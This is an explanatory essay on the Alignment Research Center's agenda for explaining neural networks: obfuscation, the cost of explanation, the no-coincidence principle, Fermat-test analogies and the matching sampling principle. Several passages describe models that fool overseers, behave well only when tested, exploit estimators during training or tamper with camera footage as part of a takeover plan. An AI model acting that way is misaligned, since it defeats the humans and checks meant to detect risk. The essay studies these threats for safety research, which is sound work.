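Factoring suggests caution about arguing from worst cases. About 96% of very large whole numbers have a prime factor below one million, which a computer can find almost at once, so cryptographers have to choose hard numbers carefully. Deliberate obfuscation often fails too. By the early 2020s, researchers had broken the published academic schemes for hiding a secret key inside code that an attacker can read, and they often used automated tools to do it. If people usually fail to hide one short key on purpose, we might not expect gradient descent to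 hide the workings of a whole network by accident. Gross and colleagues also found the same simple method in all 151 of their small transformers without needing to watch any of them train.

ARC's reply, as far as it has given one, is that we shouldn't assume the weights won't mislead us. The overview says gradient descent has optimized them to look good to us, "and quite possibly to fool us". The researcher contrasts the weights with the data, where people can learn from samples how often users ask for homework help because nothing has optimized those requests to deceive anyone, unless someone has poisoned the data. In the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026), the post announcing his return, Christiano likewise says that ARC would test its methods against a model that deliberately tries to get a low loss, including one that does so as part of a plan to take over.

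Obfuscation could also be a problem for ARC's own plan. When developers train a model to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe, gradient descent could make the model safer, or it could move the weights into a form for which the estimate is too low. Training would reward either change, even if nobody intended to hide the risk. An estimator that worked well on ordinary networks might therefore stop working once it became part of the loss.

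This reply is persuasive for the use ARC has in mind, but much less so for a one-time inspection of a network that nobody has trained against the inspection. In that case the objection is probably right, and we should try reading the weights first. ARC's argument includes no example of a network that ordinary training has made unreadable in the cryptographic sense. The 432-weight network that ARC couldn't fully explain isn't one, since ARC may have lacked a good enough method. We could learn more by running the same explaining algorithm once on the finished weights and once on the full training history, then comparing the estimates.

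### When the watching has to start

If the argument is right, a developer has to start explaining the network when training starts. For a language model, training starts with pre-training, a long stage in which the network learns to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Post-training then shapes the network into something like a helpful assistant. Someone who observed only post-training could record how the network changed during that stage, but wouldn't know how its earlier structure had formed.

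ARC therefore has to build an explanation during pre-training, before anyone knows exactly which questions about the finished model will matter, and adapt it later. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of its plans, finds this daunting. He notes that pre-training probably still uses most of the computation, so ARC can't skip it when building the explanation.

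Matolcsi also considers what would happen if ARC finished its method and took it to a laboratory that no longer trained models from scratch and only did further post-training on a base model from 2024. Nobody ran the explaining algorithm early in that model's training. His understanding was that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the laboratory to train a new model.

If the laboratory had kept the old data, code and random seeds, it could instead try to replay the original run with the explaining algorithm switched on. This would take about as much computing as the first run, and an exact replay is hard to achieve because small differences in how processors round numbers can build up. A company adapting someone else's published model usually wouldn't have these records, so it couldn't attempt a replay.

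The lucky selection example suggests that an observer may need to see more than one training run. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on their tests. An observer who saw only the winning run would miss this selection. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano uses the phrase "grad student descent" for researchers who keep adjusting their methods until something seems to work better. A complete history of the model might have to include some of these adjustments as well. And if a model kept updating its weights after release, the explaining algorithm would have to keep running too.

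### What it would cost

The alignment tax is the extra cost of making a model safe, as a share of the cost of building it without the safety work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that if finding the explanation takes as long as finding the weights, the tax is 100%, and calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". Matolcsi describes a more modest hope, in which the explaining algorithm gets an affordably small percentage of the training computation. ARC's formal statement is compatible with both plans, because it allows the explaining algorithm to take longer than training by any constant factor, but the plans are quite different for a developer.

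Developers often don't publish how much computation their largest models take, so consider a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

The 5% in the table is an example of a small percentage. The last column applies if the developer has a fixed budget that must also cover the explanation.

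| Cost of explaining | Extra operations | Total operations | Share of a fixed budget left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of training | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.26 \times 10^{26}$ | 95% |
| Same as training (100%) | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ | 50% |
| 10 times training (1,000%) | $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.32 \times 10^{27}$ | 9% |

If the original run took three months, explaining the network afterward on the same machines would take about four and a half days in the first case, three months in the second and two and a half years in the third. To finish at the same time as training, the developer would need extra machines, and in the third case they would need ten times as many as for the training.

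Competition makes the difference matter more. If the largest training runs grew fourfold every year, a developer who could spend only half its budget on training would be about six months behind a rival that skipped the explanation. If the explanation cost ten times as much as training, the developer would be about 21 months behind. Some developers might accept the first delay, especially if a government required all of them to produce explanations, but few seem likely to accept the second voluntarily.

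These figures cover only the search for the explanation. They leave out the compute needed to run the estimator and to train the model to lower the estimate. But engineers might greatly reduce a constant factor once they had a working method, as they often do with new algorithms.

A factor that grows with the size of the network would be harder to fix. A method that takes as much compute as training for a small network, but 1,000 times as much for a large one, would be useless for the models ARC cares about most. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

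## Why might finding the explanation cost no more than finding the model?

Nobody has an algorithm for explaining large networks, so nobody can measure how much compute one would need. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies instead on an argument from a post Christiano wrote for it in late 2022. He pointed out that once we have a formal definition of an explanation and a program that checks whether a candidate is good, finding an explanation is a search problem. Training a network is also a search problem, so we can compare the two.

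### Counting the trials

The comparison is simplest for exhaustive search. Suppose $n$ bits describe a model, and a developer finds it by trying every possible setting of those bits, which takes up to $2^n$ trials. If a good explanation of the model also fits into $n$ bits, someone can find it by trying every string of that length, which also takes at most $2^n$ trials.

The argument has two premises: an explanation no longer than the model exists, and checking an explanation takes no more compute than testing a model. If running the estimator took 1,000 times as long as computing a model's loss, the whole search would also take 1,000 times as long. ARC doesn't yet have a general estimator whose running time could be measured.

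The developer may also find a good model by chance. If one setting in a thousand gives a good model, random search finds one after about 1,000 trials, however many bits the model has. The search for an explanation is as short only if about one candidate in a thousand is a good explanation. So besides being short, the explanation has to be about as easy to find by chance as the model was.

Local search is closer to real training. The program starts with some model, tries small random changes, and keeps one that lowers the loss. If $k$ bits describe the change, finding it takes up to $2^k$ trials. Christiano's claim then requires that, at every step, a change of at most $k$ bits can turn a good explanation of the old model into a good explanation of the new one. This works in the small circuit from earlier, where training replaced one input and the explanation string needed one new entry.

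Each step relies on the explanation from the step before, so errors can carry over. If each update has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of a million updates without a failure is about 37%. The explaining algorithm would need a way to recover from a bad explanation, and the small change made in a single step might not be enough.

The best explanation might also change abruptly while the weights change gradually. For example, a network might memorize the answers to addition problems, then slowly come to use a general method. At some point, a description of that method becomes a better explanation than a list of memorized answers, and the two may have little in common. ARC could reply that the general method must develop in small steps, so the explanation can describe it as it develops. That seems reasonable, but nobody has shown that it always works.

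Developers train real networks with gradient descent, which doesn't try changes at random, so counting trials no longer helps. Christiano claims only that if the argument works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too. A guarantee that finding the explanation takes no longer than an exhaustive search wouldn't help in practice, because an exhaustive search over even 1,000 bits is far beyond any computer. Developers need gradient descent to improve the explanation about as quickly as it improves the model.

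A short explanation can still be very hard to find by gradient descent. A 300-digit prime takes only about 1,000 bits to write down, but someone given only the product of two such primes can't find them by gradual improvement, because a guess with 299 correct digits divides the product no better than a random guess. Watching the multiplication avoids this problem, because both primes are visible. In general, though, gradient descent needs a score that rewards partial progress, and the 2022 argument doesn't include one.

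### A pattern longer than the rules

Christiano gave a counterexample to his own premise about length. It comes from the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. About 200 bits are enough to write these rules down.

Suppose activity at one cell often precedes activity at another cell far away because a pattern of 250 cells travels between them. Describing the pattern takes about 250 bits, one for each cell. Exhaustive search would need up to $2^{200}$ trials to find the rules and up to $2^{250}$ to find the pattern, which is about $10^{15}$ times as many. Larger patterns could matter too, so the explanation could be arbitrarily longer than the rules.

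His repair uses a different kind of search. The best-known traveling pattern is the glider, a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Gliders can cause a noticeable correlation between distant cells only if they are common, and if they are common, anyone who simulates enough random cells will see them. A glider with a border of dead cells around it fills a 5 × 5 square and has 16 possible forms. If each cell starts alive with probability one half, about one square in two million contains a glider. A grid of 10,000 by 10,000 cells would start with about 50, and more would form later.

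So the computation needed to find the pattern depends on how much computation the simulation uses, not on the length of the rules. Christiano's revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding *and running* the model.

This gives up part of the original idea, because the explaining algorithm no longer just makes a small update whenever the weights change. It also has to search separately for recurring patterns in what the computation does. The search can use a lot of compute, since training a network already involves running it an enormous number of times. But it has to recognize useful patterns as well as encounter them. People easily spot a glider because it keeps its shape while it moves. We don't know whether a program could pick out the equivalent in a network's activations using about as much compute as it takes to run the network.

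The repair also works best for common patterns. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three rare conditions at once, so it would almost certainly never appear during the search. The search would have to find each condition separately and account for their combined effect.

### Does every surprising fact have a reason?

The Alignment Research Center's confidence that short explanations exist comes from a broader belief about mathematics, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. The belief is that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The center's 2025 post *A computational no-coincidence principle* illustrates this with the digits of $\pi$. Mathematicians believe that all ten digits appear equally often in the long run, although nobody has proved it. If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, there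 would be 10,000 more 3s than expected, an excess of about 33 standard deviations, which is too large to put down to luck.

The explanation doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but can prove it only by assuming unproved strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

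Matolcsi recalls that he and his colleagues at ARC went through many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a heuristic explanation that seemed about as simple as the statement. The most worrying exception was the Hadamard conjecture. It concerns square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The conjecture is that such a grid exists for every size that is a multiple of four.

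A rough calculation shows why this needs explaining. There are $2^{400}$ ways to fill a 20 × 20 grid. The grid has 190 pairs of rows, and two random rows of length 20 agree in exactly ten positions with probability of about 0.176. If we presume that the pairs are independent, the expected number of suitable grids is

$$2^{400} \times 0.176^{190} \approx 10^{-23}$$

So we should expect no Hadamard matrix of size 20, but mathematicians can construct one using the arithmetic of remainders after division by the prime 19. This construction explains why one exists at size 20, and similar constructions work for many other sizes. Nobody has found a simple reason that covers every multiple of four, although mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true.

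Matolcsi concludes that ARC is more or less committed to believing that the Hadamard conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed, which he calls an awkward belief to build an alignment agenda on. ARC notes that his critique predates much of what it now considers central, but the newer work doesn't make the conjecture any easier to explain. Still, the conjecture is only one case, and mathematicians have often taken a long time to find simple explanations.

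ARC has tried to turn Gowers's principle into a statement that someone could refute. It uses reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Take such a circuit $C$ with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits, and let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a program $V$ that reads a circuit and an advice string $\pi$, runs in polynomial time (time bounded by some fixed power of the input's length), and has these two properties:

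- For every circuit with property $P$, some $\pi$ of polynomial length makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

Property $P$ represents the outrageous coincidence. With $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of those inputs has a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,000 such cases. The chance that there are none, as property $P$ requires, is about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$. Some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property $P$ has some structure that a short string can describe.

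The 99% figure matters because if no $\pi$ could ever make $V$ accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short and easily checked proof that none exists. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false, and ARC agrees. ARC's version requires much less of $V$, which may accept any circuit whose structure *could* lead to property $P$. For example, a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest has property $P$ with a probability of about 37%, so $V$ can accept it for that structure alone, even when the property doesn't hold.

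*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that the exact percentage may not matter much, by deriving arbitrarily stronger versions of the conjecture from the original and an extra assumption. But as the percentage approaches 100%, $V$ has to rule out more circuits, which may take more time or longer advice.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one of ARC's researchers acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. ARC generated small circuits with property $P$ and found an obvious reason for the property in each case. When asked why the same should be true of large circuits, ARC mostly appealed to the intuition that Gowers had already expressed.

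ARC has established the principle in a simpler setting. If there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is connected with a probability of 1%, the resulting network should contain about a million triangles. A network with well over ten million would be thousands of standard deviations above the average. ARC found that short advice can always reveal the structure behind such an excess, provided the groups are large enough. It considers the result relatively uninteresting because these graphs can't contain structure as varied as a circuit can.

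The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction. But even a proof would leave a large gap in the argument that finding the explanation takes no more work than finding the model. With a polynomial limit on length, the advice for a circuit of a million gates could be a trillion symbols long. ARC suspects that advice of nearly the same length as the circuit would be enough, but that is a further conjecture. Short advice could still take far longer to find than the circuit did.

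### Would other approaches fail too?

Christiano had a fallback in case the search for explanations turned out to be intractable. With or without explanations, anyone who uses a predictive model to choose actions has to distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that fake the camera footage. He uses the name "tractability of discrimination" for the assumption that we can efficiently find a program that does this.

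If that assumption is false, most other approaches to alignment also face a serious problem. Developers couldn't train a model to report whether people are really safe, even with perfectly labeled examples, because no program that training could find would give the right answers. So if ARC fails to find explanations, it may have run into an obstacle that everyone else would eventually face.

ARC could also fail in a way that doesn't affect anyone else. A good enough explanation would give researchers a discriminator, but they might also be able to train one on labeled examples without being able to explain anything about the model. ARC would then have chosen a harder problem than it needed to. Christiano hoped that understanding why discrimination is possible would show that explanation is possible too. In 2022 he had no strong argument that either was possible in the worst case, and no convincing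 counterexample to either.

He looked for cases where a computation gives the same answer for two different reasons and no efficient program can tell which reason applies. For many candidates, an efficient program turned out to exist. One example is the determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix, $ad - bc$. It is zero if the top row, $a$ and $b$, is all zeros, but also if the two products happen to be equal, as in $2 \times 6 - 3 \times 4$. We can tell these apart by replacing all the nonzero entries with new random numbers. A determinant that was zero because of a row of zeros stays zero, and one that was zero by coincidence almost always changes. The same method works for much larger matrices, where the structure that forces a zero is harder to see.

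### Primes and their impostors

The hardest case Christiano found was Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number $n$, we pick a smaller number $a$ and find the remainder when we divide $a^n$ by $n$. If $n$ is prime, the remainder is always $a$. With $n = 91$ and $a = 2$, the remainder is 37, so 91 isn't prime.

Some composite numbers pass by luck. Sutherland's lecture on primality gives the example of 341, which is $11 \times 31$. It passes with $a = 2$ but fails with $a = 3$, so a second try shows that it is composite. Carmichael numbers are composite numbers that pass whatever $a$ we choose. Lecture notes from Stanford give the smallest as 561, or $3 \times 11 \times 17$. It passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. Mathematicians proved only in 1994 that there are infinitely many Carmichael numbers. They are rare, with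 646 below a billion compared with about 51 million primes.

In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to the model predicting a smiling face on camera. A prime corresponds to a real person, and a Carmichael number to someone tampering with the camera. If we pick numbers at random, nearly everything that passes is prime, so the test looks reliable. But if we search for a multiple of 3 above 3 that always passes, we can find only Carmichael numbers, because no prime qualifies. A powerful search for actions that lead to reassuring footage could similarly find actions that tamper with the camera.

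One commenter objected that a model with only Fermat's test lacks the ability to tell Carmichael numbers from primes, and contains no hidden knowledge of the difference. Christiano answered that the danger remains. The model correctly predicts that Carmichael numbers will pass the test, so a search that uses its predictions can find and exploit them, whether or not anything in the model represents how they differ from primes.

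In reality, an efficient discriminator does exist. If $n$ is prime, the only numbers below $n$ whose squares leave a remainder of 1 are 1 and $n - 1$. The Miller–Rabin test looks for exceptions. When we divide $2^{140}$ by 561 the remainder is 67, and

$$67^2 = 4{,}489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$$

Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, we know that 561 isn't prime.

The primality example is consistent with the claim that a discriminator always exists, but it casts more doubt on the claim that we could find one with little compute. People knew Fermat's test long before the 1970s, when they found efficient tests that catch Carmichael numbers. These later tests are also more complicated, so gradient descent might find Fermat's test and never reach them.

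For a given model, there may be an efficient discriminator, a program that identifies which mechanism produced each output. Benton, in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, separates this from the stronger claim that a second efficient program could take any model and construct its discriminator. Christiano thinks the stronger claim is false as stated, because someone could obfuscate the model. He hopes it becomes true if the second program also receives advice that is no harder to learn than the model was.

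For primes, this would mean that a small hint turns Fermat's test into a reliable one. There is a promising candidate. If we use $a + X$ in place of $a$, where $X$ is an unknown, then for a prime $n$

$$(a + X)^n = a + X^n$$

once we ignore multiples of $n$. With $n = 5$ and $a = 1$, for example, the left side has extra terms $5X$, $10X^2$, $10X^3$ and $5X^4$, and all of them are multiples of 5. For 561 this fails, because the coefficient of $X^3$ isn't a multiple of 561. The change to Fermat's test is tiny, although an efficient version needs a further trick to keep the polynomials short.

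But we know about this change only because mathematicians discovered it. ARC needs a general procedure that could have suggested it without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano called "a tall order". The claim that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart might have a formal version that is both true and strong enough to rule out this kind of tampering. In 2022 Christiano put the chance of that at about 20%.

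### What mathematicians have managed to explain

When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026, he made a new argument for the same bet. Working by hand, mathematicians have discovered thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds far more complex phenomena inside neural networks. If we knew how to set up the search, perhaps gradient descent could find explanations for them too.

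He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he is less confident that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. The history of mathematics gives him some optimism about the second claim, but he still puts its probability at "less than 50-50".

The historical record shows that people usually find an explanation eventually. It gives weaker support to the claim ARC needs, that finding the explanation takes about as much work as making the discovery. In 1978 the mathematician John McKay noticed that 196,884, a number from the theory of certain functions, is one more than 196,883, a number from the study of a huge symmetry group called the Monster. In 1992 Richard Borcherds proved a conjecture that accounts for the match. Explaining it took several mathematicians 14 years, although noticing it took only one addition. But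 the work of discovery should also include the decades spent producing the two numbers, which makes the comparison far less lopsided.

There is also a selection effect. Mathematicians tend to work on questions where they expect to find a satisfying answer, and they drop many that look hopeless. Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether or not it has a satisfying explanation.

A critic of the no-coincidence principle makes a related point in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*. He argues that most true statements are true for no particular reason, and that mathematicians mostly study the exceptions. He cites Stephen Wolfram's idea that for many simple systems, there is no shortcut to running them. For instance, we might run an arbitrary simple program and find that it stops after exactly 100 steps. Another example comes from the Collatz problem, which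 repeatedly applies a rule to a number: if it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add one. Every starting number that anyone has tried eventually reaches 1. The critic expects that some similar rules might show an equally striking pattern without any deeper reason.

Hilton replies that we should count how many possibilities we chose from. Ten bits can specify 1,024 programs. If a behavior has a 1% chance of occurring in each, we should expect about ten to have it, so none of them needs a special explanation. The principle applies only when we use $n$ bits to pick out something whose probability was far smaller than $2^{-n}$.

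We can apply the same standard to a neural network. Suppose 1,000 bits describe its weights, and it correctly predicts 1,000 coin flips that it saw in training. We should expect about one of the $2^{1000}$ possible networks to do this by luck, so there is nothing to explain beyond the weights. If it correctly predicted 10,000 results from a computation that merely looked random, we could rule out luck, and there would have to be a reason. Hilton's reply therefore answers the example of the program that stops after 100 steps, and most examples like it.

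The critic's other example, which is harder to dismiss, is Kurt Gödel's result that in any formal system, some short statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC answers that its explanations aren't proofs, so they can be much shorter. The critic responds that any formal system for heuristic arguments will have its own limits, and that some true statements beyond those limits will look like coincidences. He doesn't construct a circuit that would refute ARC's conjecture, and gradient descent may never produce anything like one. But if someone found such a circuit, ARC would need a separate reason to think that trained networks are different, because the no-coincidence principle is supposed to hold for every computation.

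## How is the claim stated precisely?

To test whether explanations are about as easy to find as the things they explain, we need to define when an explanation is good enough. Mathematicians decide this by reading the explanation, but a search algorithm needs a standard that a computer can apply. ARC counts an explanation as good enough if it lets an estimator match the accuracy of sampling in about the same computing time.

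In *Competing with sampling*, Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center builds the matching sampling principle from this standard, starting with a version that has a loophole.

### How accurate is sampling?

Let $M$ be an architecture, meaning the arrangement of a network's layers and connections, and let $M_\theta$ be the network with that architecture and weights $\theta$. The network takes a string $x$ of $n$ bits and returns a number. For ARC's purposes, we can count a catastrophe detector as part of the network, meaning a second model that returns 1 if the first model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average of $M_\theta(x)$ over all inputs is then the probability of a catastrophe.

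The inputs are uniformly random bits. Real models aren't run on random bits, but a generative model can turn them into realistic pictures or text, and we can count that generative model as part of the network.

If we sample $N$ random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$. Neyman sets $N = 1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, so the expected squared error is

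$$\varepsilon^2 \,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

Suppose a network outputs 1 on 30% of its inputs and 0 on the rest. The variance is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ we need 10,000 runs, and the expected squared error is 0.000021, so the estimate is typically off by about half a percentage point. Halving this typical error takes four times as many runs.

### A first version

The estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ takes the weights, an explanation string $\pi$ and a tolerance. In Neyman's first version, every architecture $M$ has an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ such that, for all weights $\theta$, there is an explanation $\pi$ of length at most $O(|\theta|)$ with which the following hold for every $\varepsilon > 0$:

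1. $\mathbb{G}_M$ runs in time $O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$.
2. Its squared error is no larger than the expected squared error of sampling:

$$\bigl(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\bigr)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

3. $\mathbb{G}_M$ is mechanistic.

The letter $O$ means "up to a constant factor", and the constant has to stay the same as networks of a given kind get larger. Otherwise $\mathbb{G}_M$ could run a network on all $2^n$ inputs, and we could call $2^n$ a constant.

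The order of the conditions matters too. One estimator has to work for every network with the same architecture, so facts about a particular network's weights have to come from $\pi$, not from the estimator's design. And because $\pi$ can't depend on the tolerance, the estimator has to use the same explanation at every tolerance and compute for longer to be more accurate.

Neyman gives two reasons for limiting $\pi$ to roughly the length of $\theta$. First, ARC wants to learn the explanation by gradient descent alongside the network, and each update to a much longer string would take much longer than an update to the weights. The second reason comes from the no-coincidence principle. It would itself be an outrageous coincidence if a network of a million bits had far more than a million bits of non-redundant structure. The matching sampling principle therefore has a much tighter length limit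 than ARC's conjecture about reversible circuits, which allows advice of any polynomial length.

### What does "mechanistic" rule out?

If the estimator didn't have to be mechanistic, sampling would satisfy the principle, at least on average over its random draws. $\mathbb{G}_M$ could ignore $\pi$, run the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs and return the average output. Banning random numbers wouldn't fix this, because the estimator could use a fixed list of inputs that look random. The principle could therefore be a bold conjecture or trivial, depending on what "mechanistic" means, and ARC hasn't formally defined the term.

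Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces a network's average output from its structure, while sampling assumes that the inputs we tried are representative of the rest. Neyman illustrates the difference with an example in which $\pi$ contains almost no information about the network. A crude calculation suggests that the network's average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time.

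Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return

$$\frac{100}{2^n}$$

The estimator has the outputs for 100 inputs, which contribute 1 each, and no structural reason to change its estimate of 0 for the others. With $n = 20$, its estimate of the average output is about 0.0001. If the network outputs 1 on every input, this is almost as wrong as an estimate can be. ARC responds that such a network must have a short explanation for always outputting 1, and that the estimator should return 1 only once it has that explanation.

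If a network behaves well whenever it detects that it's being tested, good behavior on 100 tests is poor evidence about its behavior elsewhere. In its 2026 account of the research, ARC therefore applies the rule to every part of a model as well as to the whole. If two neurons are active together on 100 inputs, the estimator may not assume that they usually are. It also may not build a complicated object out of the model, sample it 100 times and trust the average, because this would still rely on sampling, though less obviously.

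ARC's account includes an example from number theory. Suppose we want to compare how many whole numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors with how many have an odd number, counting repeated factors (so $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$ has three). We score each number +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, and estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 530 even counts and 470 odd ones, so the scores add up to 60. Sampling gives an average of $60/1{,}000 = 0.06$. A mechanistic estimator might instead rely on the presumption that the scores average zero and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It then returns $60/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000006.

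If the scores behave like independent coin flips, the mechanistic estimate is much better. The true average of about a billion such scores would typically be about 0.00003 away from zero, while an average of 1,000 scores would typically be off by about 0.03. Mathematicians have proved that the scores average out to zero in the long run, but not that they are independent. If they are not, the estimate could be very inaccurate. ARC claims that some argument would then explain the pattern, and that the estimator could use it as advice.

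ARC allows the estimator to choose the 1,000 numbers at random, but not to assume that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. Using randomness to decide what to examine could help with patterns such as gliders in the Game of Life. An estimator could run the simulation, detect a glider, and then calculate from the rules where it will go.

Many of ARC's mechanistic methods work through a computation step by step. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a family of them called deduction–projection estimators. These estimators compute the effect of one step, simplify the result so that it doesn't grow exponentially, and move on to the next. We did a very simple version of this when we multiplied averages through the small circuit and kept only one number for each gate.

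So we can recognize clear cases on both sides, but not every case in between. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) currently relies on its own judgment. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC has discretion over who receives its $10,000 and $20,000 prizes for estimating the outputs of random networks, and it is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in those that rely heavily on sampling. Discretion is reasonable for a contest, but it makes the general conjecture hard to refute, because people could disagree about whether a proposed estimator counts.

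The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, suggests that the principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability. It can't yet, because the definition would use the term it is meant to define.

### When only ten bits matter

Neyman's second example shows the separate roles of $\pi$ and the estimator. A circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple calculation gives an estimated average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs, which reduces the typical error to 0.005.

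With $2^{100}$ possible inputs, a gap of 0.01 is far too large to arise by chance if the outputs are independent, so the circuit must have some structure. Perhaps several gates share inputs, as in the earlier small circuit. Then $\pi$ should specify which gates, and the estimator might find the right average without running the circuit.

Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output. These ten bits have 1,024 possible settings, and the circuit outputs 1 for 502 of them, or 49%. If each output were a coin flip, we would expect 512 ones, give or take 16, so 502 is unsurprising. In this case $\pi$ should state that the other 90 bits have no effect. It shouldn't state the 49% figure, which is due to chance and has no explanation, so the estimator has to find that figure by running the circuit.

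With time for 1,024 runs, the estimator tries each setting of the first ten bits once, with the other 90 set to zero. It gets 502 ones and returns the exact average, $502/1{,}024$. Sampling with the same number of runs would typically be off by 0.016, because it would test some settings several times and miss others.

With time for only 512 runs, the estimator tries half the settings. Suppose 251 of them give 1. It has no information about the other 512 settings, so it counts half of them as ones:

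$$\frac{251 + 256}{1{,}024} \approx 0.495$$

The true average is 0.490, so the estimate is off by about 0.005 in this case. We can also work out the typical error over many circuits of this kind, with 1,024 outputs that are as good as random:

| Runs | Typical error of the estimator | Typical error of sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.015 | 0.063 |
| 512 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| 960 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0.016 |

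The estimator's advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where its typical error is half that of sampling. This is why ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling. When the estimator has time to check much but not all of the randomness, even the best mechanistic estimate may be only slightly better than sampling.

The example also shows why the principle might be true in general. If 40 bits mattered instead of ten, there would be about a trillion settings, too many to check. But chance has much less effect on an average of a trillion outputs, which would typically differ from 0.5 by only about 0.0000005. The estimator can return 0.5 without running the circuit, while sampling would need about a trillion runs to be as accurate. If the true average were 0.49, we could rule out chance, and $\pi$ would have to include whatever further structure was responsible. So either we can check every case,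 or chance makes little difference, or there is structure for $\pi$ to include.

This argument is persuasive when we can cleanly separate structure from randomness, as we can here because we made up the circuit. For a real network, the argument assumes that a short string can record all the structure that matters, and that the estimator can use the string in the time allowed. These two assumptions are the main things ARC would have to prove.

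### What if the explanation contains the answer?

The first version has a loophole. The explanation may be any string, so it could just be the number 0.49. The estimator would read the number and return it, which is fast and accurate but explains nothing.

Neyman closes the loophole with a test that works a bit like an exam. A student who knows the only question in advance can memorize the answer, but one who might face any of a huge number of questions has to understand the subject. The network now takes two inputs, $(c, x)$. The context $c$ is a random string that determines the question, and the estimator has to find the average over $x$ for that context. The explanation has to be fixed before anyone draws $c$. The accuracy requirement becomes

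$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\bigr]$$

The other requirements are the same as before. This is the version of the matching sampling principle that ARC is willing to defend.

For a language model, $c$ might determine the instructions at the start of a conversation and $x$ everything that follows. If $c$ has 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ possible questions. An explanation about as long as GPT-3's weights has room for a few hundred billion numbers, so it could list only a negligible fraction of the answers. The repair doesn't work for short contexts, because if $c$ has only ten bits, a table of 1,024 answers would easily fit. But the principle is supposed to hold for every architecture, including those with long contexts, where no table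 would fit.

The estimator only has to be accurate on average over contexts $c$. Some networks could run $c$ as a computer program. For a few choices of $c$, that program might have intricate structure that $\pi$ couldn't describe, because $\pi$ can't depend on $c$. To be accurate on every context, the estimator would have to analyze any program without an explanation of it.

In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's critique, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano describes how this should work in practice. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that is good enough for typical questions. For a very specific question that takes $n$ bits to describe, the estimator may need another $n$ bits of advice. The advice for a thousand-bit question would therefore add very little to the explanation.

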